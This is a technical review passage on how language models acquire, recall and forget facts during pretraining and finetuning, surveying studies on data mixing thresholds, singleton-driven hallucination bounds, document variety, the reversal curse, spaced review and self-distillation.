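A pretrained model already knows how to look up facts about a subject, so finetuning may not involve the same plateau. Consistent with this, when Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about one group of people after another, it generally learned the later groups more easily. If so, the sixty essays that mention the pilot's profession would do little to help the model learn the repair date, because frequent facts helped by building attention patterns that a pretrained model already has.

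### Competition from other training data

The training data in those experiments was all biographies, whereas in ordinary pretraining any one source is mixed with a great deal of other text. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text and varied the share of biographies, which they call the mixing ratio. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but its accuracy was about 80% when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, had a similarly sharp threshold at around 30%.

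Longer training did not fix this. With biographies making up 20% of the data, the researchers trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, in varying wording, but the model's accuracy was still close to zero.

The explanation Gu and colleagues give is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose a fraction r of the training data consists of biographies, and p is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction in the biographies depends on one particular fact. Storing one bit of that fact reduces the average loss by r × p. If using the same bit for web text would reduce the loss on web text by g, an ideal learner stores the fact only when

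r × p > (1 − r) × g

A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so g is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that using one more bit of the model's capacity for web text would reduce the average loss by one millionth of a bit, and that each fact appears once every 1.5 million tokens. Using that bit to store facts instead would reduce the loss by only 0.67 millionths, so the ideal learner stores none of them. If the developer deletes half the biographies and shows the rest twice as often, the reduction rises to 1.33 millionths, and the learner stores all the facts that remain.

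Real models behaved much like this. The 410-million-weight model's accuracy was almost zero when the researchers used all 1.28 million biographies. It rose to 37% when they kept only half of them, but was still almost zero when they kept 62.5%.

The theory also predicts how the minimum frequency of a fact depends on the number of weights M:

minimum frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow, and is unrelated to the α in the experiment on uneven frequencies. The predicted exponent was 1.28, and the one measured on biographies was 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

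Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in three families of open models. They used PopQA, a 2023 dataset by Mallen and colleagues that pairs 14,000 questions with the monthly page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. Larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects. Page views are only a proxy for frequency, since a page's readership may not match the number of documents that state a fact.

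These results complicate Chang and colleagues' account, in which a model fails to learn rare facts because each gain fades before the next exposure. In Gu and colleagues' longest run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens, while Chang and colleagues' estimates suggest that gains in a 7-billion-weight model last at least 70 billion tokens. A model a hundredth of that size may forget much sooner, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But they suggest that competition for capacity can prevent learning even when exposures come close together.

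### What changes in finetuning

The counts above come mostly from pretraining, so they don't apply directly to a small finetuning set. In the OLMo data, 108 documents were spread across 1.7 trillion tokens. Davidson and colleagues needed only ten sentences per fact, repeated over several passes, because finetuning concentrates the exposures and little else competes with them.

The mixture threshold may not matter if the developer trains only on the pilot's essays, because the mixture then contains no web text. It could matter if the developer adds a lot of general text to protect the model's other abilities. Gu and colleagues saw the effect in continued pretraining. When they trained an existing 410-million-weight model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies, discarding half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned. But they trained for up to 32 billion tokens, and their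 theory assumes that the model trains long enough to find the best use of its capacity. Three passes over 200 essays would not be long enough.

The order of events probably does carry over. Recognition came before recall in finetuning and, less certainly, in the commercial models. Larger models also needed fewer exposures in most of these experiments, although Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

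### Facts seen once and the rate of false statements

Facts that appear exactly once in the training data also affect what a model says about facts it has never seen. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that the share of such one-off facts sets a minimum rate of false statements for a certain kind of model. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. For example, if 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people who appear in it only once, then about 20% of new statements drawn from the same source will be about people who are not in the sample.

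If a model trained on that sample is calibrated, its probabilities match the frequencies in the source, so about 20% of the birthday statements it generates should also be new. The training data doesn't include the birthdays of the people in these new statements, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of the statements will be false. About 20% of the model's birthday statements are therefore false, even though every statement in its training data was true.

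Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

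where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%.

The formula assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a single source and that the model answers questions from the same source. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, and that each answer can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when facts can be worded in many ways or when the training data contain mistakes. But a model that can infer facts it has not seen can do better than the formula suggests.

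The errors in the theorem concern questions that the training data never answered, so even a model that recalled every training example perfectly would have this error rate. The number of singletons only indicates how many such questions there are. The theorem does not mean that a model will forget or misstate the facts it saw once. If a user asks the pilot's chatbot when the pilot last replaced her anchor chain, which no essay mentions, the model may invent a date. This is a different danger from failing to recall the repair date.

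The formula gives no guarantee for a set as small as hers. With 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, so the formula's minimum error rate is below zero whatever the singleton rate is.

The main objection is that a model need not be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because correcting the total probability of the model's likelier answers, when it is too high or too low, reduces the loss. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

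Poor calibration alone does not prevent false statements. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under assumptions close to those of Kalai and Vempala, any model with a positive innovation rate will very probably make false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot remove the problem while the model still makes statements outside that data. The framework counts a statement as true only if it could occur in the source of the training data, and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This suits arbitrary facts like birthdays much better than arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases.

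Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model could learn when to decline to answer. As soon as their model began to recall facts about people in its training data, it began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. But it was less confident in these answers than in its answers about people in the training data, so its confidence is some indication of whether an answer is reliable.

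Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, directly tested the link between singletons (facts seen once) and false statements. They first trained bigram models on lists of facts about films. These models choose each item based only on the previous one. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. They then finetuned four language models on invented biographies, varying the share of singletons from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer false statements.

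Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce false statements by making the models overconfident about some of the facts. In the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. In T5-Small, this cut the rate of false statements by about 40% without lowering accuracy on direct questions, although accuracy would have risen slightly more without the repetition. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition at the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

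The improvement may be less useful than it sounds for a chatbot like the pilot's. Miao and Kearns measured false statements in text that the models generated freely, and a model can improve on that measure by returning more often to the facts it knows best. A chatbot can't choose its subject that way when a user asks about the anchor chain.

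## Why do varied documents teach a fact better than repeated copies?

Sixty different essays that mention the pilot's profession teach it better than sixty copies of one essay, even though the number of exposures is the same. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) separated the number of exposures from the variety of the texts. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. In the basic dataset, each person had one biography, and the six facts always came in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on 540 passes through these texts. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on questions about the other half, so the finetuning could teach the model the form of the questions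 but not the answers to the test.

The model had memorised the biographies. Given the text before a fact, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, getting a third of the birth dates right and doing poorly on everything else. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

Giving each person several biographies changed the result:

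| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings the same, so each person presumably appeared about as often as before, and each version about a fifth as often. Reordering the sentences without rewording them helped more than rewording them in a fixed order.

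### What the model attaches a fact to

Repeated copies let a model predict a fact from the details that come before it, rather than from the person's name alone. Suppose a biography always gives the person's employer in the fifth sentence, after their name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. Any of these can help to predict the employer, so a model can memorise the biography by learning that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta. Learning this doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name.

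Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state. They froze the trained model, fed it biographies and applied the probes at several points in the text. After training on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. After training on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it was right almost every time from the first point tested. The text had given none of the six facts by then, so the model had attached the employer to the name.

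This explains why the first model did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name, and why order mattered so much. If the employer follows the university in one biography and the birth city in another, only the name always comes before the employer. Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also helped.

The same thing happens when the model is already pretrained. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-3B on one biography each of 10,000 invented people, and then on questions about half of them. When asked about the other half, the model gave the right birth date, which came first in each biography, 78.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 47.8% for the second fact and to between 16% and 22% for the next three. It was 31.3% for the last fact, blood type, which is easier to guess.

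Kirchenbauer and colleagues used more natural documents, describing each fictional event in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They held some of these texts back from training. At first, a model's loss fell on both the training texts and the held-back texts, so what it learned carried over to other texts. Later, its loss on the held-back texts rose while it memorised the training texts word for word. Holding back every news article or every blog post made little difference to how much the model improved on questions about the events.

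In those experiments, fictional texts made up 5% of the training data and ordinary web text made up the rest. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to go straight to memorising the texts verbatim. A developer who trains only on the pilot's essays is using a 100% share. The developer could hold back an essay that mentions her profession to see when the model starts reciting the essays instead of learning from them, but this check is impossible for the repair date, which appears in only one essay.

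### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill and colleagues compared repetition with variety in pretrained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Repeated training used the same statement of an invented fact in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 different examples, which included rewordings of the fact, questions about it with answers, consequences of it, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicted. Both kinds of training took 24 steps with one example per step, so the number of exposures was the same.

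The gap between lenient and strict scores was 26 to 28 points after repeated training but 3 or 4 points after varied training, so models trained on varied documents could usually use a fact that they could state. This held for both model sizes and, in the smaller model, for both full finetuning and LoRA.

More repetition did not have the same effect. When O'Neill and colleagues extended repeated training to 192 steps, the smaller model still did well when asked for the fact, but did not consistently improve on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge.

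Some of the varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model might have learned conclusions like those in the test instead of working them out. To check, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on 24 examples that only stated the fact or asked for it. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so rewording alone accounted for most of the benefit.

### How later training affects earlier facts

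The difference was even larger when the researchers taught the 4-billion-weight model twenty facts, one at a time. They merged each LoRA correction into the weights before training on the next fact. At the end, they asked about the first nineteen facts and graded the answers strictly. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on one repeated statement per fact, and 46% after training on varied examples of each fact. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

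O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples protect a fact by storing it more firmly. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, and changed the type of training for each part separately. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after both parts.

| | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

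The training used for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, but the training used for the first fact made no clear difference.

A likely explanation is that repeating one sentence teaches the model to produce that sentence whatever the question is. This fits the wrong answers described earlier, most of which contained material from a later fact. Earlier statements also kept more of their raised probability under varied training. Counting each of three runs separately, the model got every question wrong for only three facts after varied training, compared with 54 after repeated training. After twenty rounds of varied training, the model often could not recall the facts, but it could still use them, answering 77.4% of the harder questions correctly when the researchers put the facts back in the prompt.

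Part of the benefit of varied examples may also come from smaller weight updates. Twenty-four steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. They did test whether successive LoRA corrections interfered with each other by using the same directions in the weights. When they pushed the corrections towards different directions, the model scored 46.7% on the harder questions about earlier facts, compared with 44.4% without the push, which is not a clear improvement.

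The model still got worse at other tasks when trained on varied documents. After training on twenty facts, its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

These experiments are more like updating the pilot's chatbot repeatedly than training it once on all 200 essays. If the developer later adds a new date by training the chatbot on copies of a single sentence, it might start giving that date when asked about the rudder.

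### Practice on other facts

Variety could help because the model must be trained on several wordings of each fact, or because it needs practice in answering from what it has learned. If practice is enough, the varied examples can be about other facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved a model's accuracy on others. They added 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead of celebrities did not help. The probes suggested that training on celebrities had also led the model to attach the original people's facts to their names.

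Mixing questions into the training data can have a similar effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the single biographies together with questions about half the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. In finetuning experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.7% when it trained on biographies and questions together, and 35.9% when the questions came afterwards. The mixed run had about 10,600 updates and the two-stage run about 7,200, so longer training may account for some of the gain. But both models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, so poor memorisation doesn't explain the two-stage model's lower score.

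Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two explanations more cleanly. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages:

1. Both copies learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts as statements and in four more forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer.
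2. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new countries, using statements only. Each new fact had about eleven exposures.

Afterwards, both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries tested. The researchers then tried the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had trained on. The copy that had practised several forms gave the right capital 97.7% of the time, and the other copy 0.0% of the time. The other copy still scored zero when the second stage was made four times as long.

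The practice helped even when its facts were false. In one control, the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, and in another it used currencies instead of capitals. The table gives average accuracy on the new capitals for two forms not used in training, "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:".

| First stage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.2% |
| Five forms, correct capitals | 98.5% |
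| Wrong capitals | 68.1% |
| Currencies | 94.4% |

Wrong capitals also helped, so the first stage must have taught the model something about how to respond to the prompt. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the wrong capitals and the currencies appeared in fewer forms and in different amounts of text.

The untrained forms were also close to forms the model had practised. For example, "- Capital of X:" differs from "Capital of A:" mainly by a hyphen. Accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5% on "X's capital is", which shared no two neighbouring tokens with any practised form. Practice therefore helped much more with similar wordings than with new wordings in general. A better pretrained model may also need less practice. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list form after training only on statements.

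### Changing the model's internal state

Jang and colleagues next intervened in the internal computation of the copy that had trained only on statements. The model predicts the next token from the vector it has calculated at the last position in the text. The researchers gave the model "- Capital of X:" and, in an early layer, replaced the vector at the last position with the one the model had produced for "The capital of X is".

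Replacing the list prompt's vector with one from the statement form raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. The replacement vector could not have been supplying the answer, because a vector from a prompt about a different country raised accuracy to 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency raised it to 94.6%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. The model had learned the capitals but could not recall them from the state the list prompt produced.

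The state during training mattered too. Jang and colleagues trained the model on the same statements, but shifted the vector just before each answer towards the one that another form of request would produce. When they tested the model without any shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with random shifts.

This fits how a training step changes a model. A correction made on one prompt helps with a new prompt to the extent that the two produce similar internal vectors. If a fact appears in only one wording, training ties it to a narrow range of vectors. Several wordings widen that range, and training on other facts can make different forms of request produce more similar vectors.

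Such practice may take less work than rewriting every fact. When Jang and colleagues put 5% of the new facts into question-like forms, recall through the list form rose from 0% to 38.1% for facts that had appeared only as statements. When they put the same 5% into reworded statements instead, recall was 0.3%. Training the pilot's chatbot on questions and answers about her profession might therefore make the repair date a little easier to recall. But Jang and colleagues used short, isolated statements, and when a date appears in the middle of an essay, it also matters what the model associates it with.

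Zhang and colleagues found evidence that this second problem can matter more than the question format. In their two-stage model, the internal states before an answer differed considerably between a long biography and a short question. Most of the difference disappeared when they shortened the biography to a single sentence, even though it was still a statement rather than a question.

### The reversal curse

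Rewording does not help if every version gives the information in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same direction.

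| Training texts | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave a model a description it had only seen after a name, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Training had left no measurable trace of the reverse link, not even one too weak to produce an answer. Enlarging the dataset from 3,000 documents to 40,000 did not help. Adding other facts in both directions did not help either, although that kind of practice had worked for question forms. GPT-4 could reverse a fact easily when the prompt contained it.

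The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data more often mentioned the celebrity before the parent, though they could not inspect the data.

Models struggle with reversed questions because next-token training on "A is B" rewards producing B after A, but never A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, training on one direction leaves the weights that would hold the opposite link at zero, so the correct answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one.

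Remedies train the model to predict each side of a fact from the other. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out. A model with 4 billion weights then answered 45.0% of the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, against almost none after ordinary training. The score fell to zero if the blanks never covered the name.

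Even then, the model seems to have stored a fact and its reversed version as two separate associations rather than as one fact it could use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal states for the two versions, and a simple classifier could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts.

A developer who rewrites the sentence about the pilot's rudder should therefore vary the order of the date and the event as well as the wording. If thirty versions all end with the date, the chatbot probably won't be able to say what happened on 14 March 2019. A version that begins "On 14 March 2019" would at least train it to recall the event from the date.

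### Spacing

Besides repeating the pilot's profession, the sixty essays mention it in varied contexts, which makes it harder for the model to tie the fact to any one preceding sentence. They also contain varied cues, so more kinds of question can prompt the model to recall it. The essays are usually spread out over training too, but so are sixty identical copies if the developer shuffles them among other texts. Spacing is therefore separate from variety, and there is less evidence that it helps.

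Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, tested when to repeat passages while updating models on new Wikipedia text. Up to a fifth of each batch could be older text, to limit forgetting. One version of the training chose passages at random, and another used a schedule borrowed from flashcard programs. Under that schedule, a passage the model predicted well returned after 1 step, then 6, then at intervals that initially grew about two and a half times with each review. A passage it predicted badly returned at the next step.

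| Accuracy on older material | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Random review | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Scheduled review | 49.0% | 51.6% |

The schedule's results did not come only from its focus on difficult passages. When Atreya and colleagues always chose the passages TinyLlama predicted worst, without planned intervals, its accuracy on older material was only 27.4%.

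The smaller model's results probably exaggerate the benefit. The questions were in the style of a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. A score of 11.7% suggests that the model had trouble answering in the required format, on top of any knowledge it had lost. The larger model's gain of 5.4 points is a more conservative estimate of the benefit.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of spacing, because the schedule changed which passages the model saw again as well as when it saw them. The results mainly support spacing as a way to keep old knowledge during a long update. But finetuning on the pilot's essays takes so few steps that spacing would probably help little.

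## How does finetuning treat facts the model already knows?

Finetuning on a text changes the model little if the text states a fact the model already knows, such as that Aberdeen is in Scotland. Finetuning on questions and answers changes it slightly more. If a user asks which country Aberdeen is in, a model that has only had pretraining may continue with more questions or a paragraph about the harbour. Because the model already knows the fact, finetuning mostly teaches it to reply with a short answer, and this carries over to other questions.

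A model can learn this answer format while learning almost no facts, as Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it could already answer and 8,000 that it could not. When they trained only the attention layers, the finetuned model answered 94.6% of the known questions correctly, but only 1.0% of the new ones.

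### Four degrees of knowledge

A model may answer a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another, so whether it knows a fact is a matter of degree. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this in PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked it each question many times without documents, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt. They recorded the answer the model considered most probable, and also drew answers at random according to its probabilities. This gave four categories:

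| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | not needed |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | not needed |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct |

The researchers then finetuned the model on mixtures of known and Unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model took much longer to fit the Unknown examples than the known ones. As it fit them, it began to miss questions it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples it had learned.

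Stopping finetuning early avoids most of this harm. When accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, so stopping then doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

The errors also spread to kinds of fact that were not in the finetuning data. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as a habit the model learns from Unknown facts, because training on them rewards answers that its existing knowledge does not support. When they replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model still answered.

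MaybeKnown facts, rather than HighlyKnown ones, were the most useful training examples. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They grouped facts by how often the original model completed them correctly, finetuned for one pass on 1,920 facts from one group, and tested the model on other facts about the same topics. The table shows accuracy on the best-known test facts and the average over all five groups.

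| Facts used for finetuning | Llama 3 8B, best-known | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 70B, best-known | Llama 3 70B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct before | 83.5% | 45.5% | 72.1% | 40.8% |
| Correct 25–50% of the time | 90.7% | 57.5% | 85.9% | 54.9% |
| Correct over 75% of the time | 93.2% | 53.9% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

The harm therefore also occurs in larger models. On the best-known facts, the choice of training data made a difference of about 18 points in the larger model and 10 in the smaller one. The models did best with only 240 examples, whichever group the examples came from. Each model saw each fact only once, so it probably learned few of the new ones. This suggests that some of the harm occurs before a model has learned the facts.

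### Why obscure facts make poor training examples

Even facts that appeared in the original training data can do harm if the model has stored them weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, took PopQA questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor" and split them into two halves, one about popular subjects and one about obscure ones. They finetuned a model on each half and tested it on questions with other answers, so it could not score by repeating one of the three. Accuracy was 20.1% without finetuning, 37.4% after training on obscure subjects and 44.5% after training on popular ones.

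Their explanation is that the model has two ways to answer a question about someone's occupation. It can use what it has stored about that person, or it can ignore the name and guess a common occupation. If the stored link is weak, guessing reduces the loss more, so training shifts attention away from the name and towards the general wording of the question. In a simplified transformer with one layer, Ghosal and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to

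s − p

where s measures how well the information stored under the subject's name would correct the model's current error, and p measures the same for the question's wording. When s is larger, training increases attention to the name. When p is larger, training reduces it, including for other people, because all questions of that type share the same wording.

A strongly stored fact can still determine the answer when the model attends less to the name, but a weakly stored one may not. This fits the PopQA results, where the two finetuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on less popular ones. A developer who wants better answers about obscure people may therefore do better to finetune on famous ones. On history questions from MMLU, a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 61.4% after training on the half it knew best, 58.8% after training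 on everything and 55.6% after training on the half it knew least.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of attention after finetuning on entirely new facts. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth year, death year, university and subject of study of invented people. They then finetuned it on questions about all four, but the questions about one of them, such as the university, covered only people who were not in the earlier training. The model's accuracy on universities fell by more than half for the people who were, and its attention to their names weakened. Adding a penalty for changing the attention layers' outputs greatly reduced the drop in accuracy on that kind of fact.

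Finetuning did more damage when all the examples of a kind of fact were new than when some were already known, even if the number of new examples was the same. When the last fifth of the training data consisted of known facts, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same data in random order.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

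Kaplan and colleagues used only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, to separate learning the answer format from learning facts. They tested forgetting on HighlyKnown facts that they left out of training, which were of the same four kinds as the training facts, such as the country a place is in. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before finetuning. If the pilot's chatbot invented a date for her new anchor chain, this would not count, because the model never knew the date.

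In the first pass or two over the data, the model learned the answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such decline when the researchers left the new facts out of the training data.

| Training | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
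| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All layers, known facts only | not trained | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. That suits a developer who wants to change only a chatbot's style. In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, however, training all the attention weights did not restrict learning enough, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the four attention matrices in each layer.

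Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while penalising changes to its other predictions. The researchers first trained the model on the known questions for one pass and saved a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then continued training on all 16,000 questions with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss, which pushes the model towards the answers in the training data. L_distill measures how far its predictions have moved from the teacher's, averaged over the texts in a batch:

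L_distill = (τ² / n) Σⱼ KL( softmax(tⱼ / τ) ∥ softmax(zⱼ / τ) )

At position j in a text of n tokens, tⱼ holds the teacher's scores for every possible next token and zⱼ holds the scores of the model being trained. The KL divergence, KL(p ∥ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is zero when the probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The temperature τ controls how much the most likely tokens dominate the comparison, and τ² offsets τ's effect on the size of the gradient. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

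A model can learn a new answer despite this penalty, as a simplified calculation shows. When λ and τ are both 1, the loss at the answer token is lowest when each probability is halfway between the teacher's probability and the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Suppose a place is in Greece, but the teacher gives "Greece" a probability of 0.02 and "Italy" 0.60. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "Greece" 0.51 and "Italy" 0.30. At that point the model answers correctly, but it leaves more probability on the alternatives than it would after ordinary training.

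With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it. Applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the teacher worked nearly as well, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit. The benefit seems to come from preserving the teacher's probabilities for plausible rival answers.

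The results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on held-out facts was 11 or 12 points lower after ordinary finetuning than after training on known facts alone, and 2 or 3 points lower after self-distillation. Models lost MaybeKnown facts more easily. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy on them fell from 64% to 43% with ordinary finetuning, but only to 58% with self-distillation.

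These tests used short, isolated questions. Kaplan and colleagues also finetuned the smaller model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Under ordinary finetuning, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points under self-distillation. But ordinary finetuning had first raised accuracy, so the final score was only 2.6 points below the original model's, a difference of six answers on the 229-question test.

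### Limited capacity, a habit of guessing, or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Limited capacity:** new facts displace old ones because the model runs out of room. Forgetting should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **A habit of guessing:** training on unknown facts teaches the model to answer without relying on what it knows. New facts should then do similar damage whatever their subjects are called.
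- **Interference:** new facts disturb old ones whose subjects have similar internal representations. Damage should then depend on how similar the subjects are.

To separate these, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

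Finetuning on a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 38 to 41 points when the facts were about the name-like places, and by about 4 points when they were about the random identifiers. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the damage depended on the subjects of the facts.

The researchers then replaced one or two tokens of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They measured similarity to real cities in the original model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

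| 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

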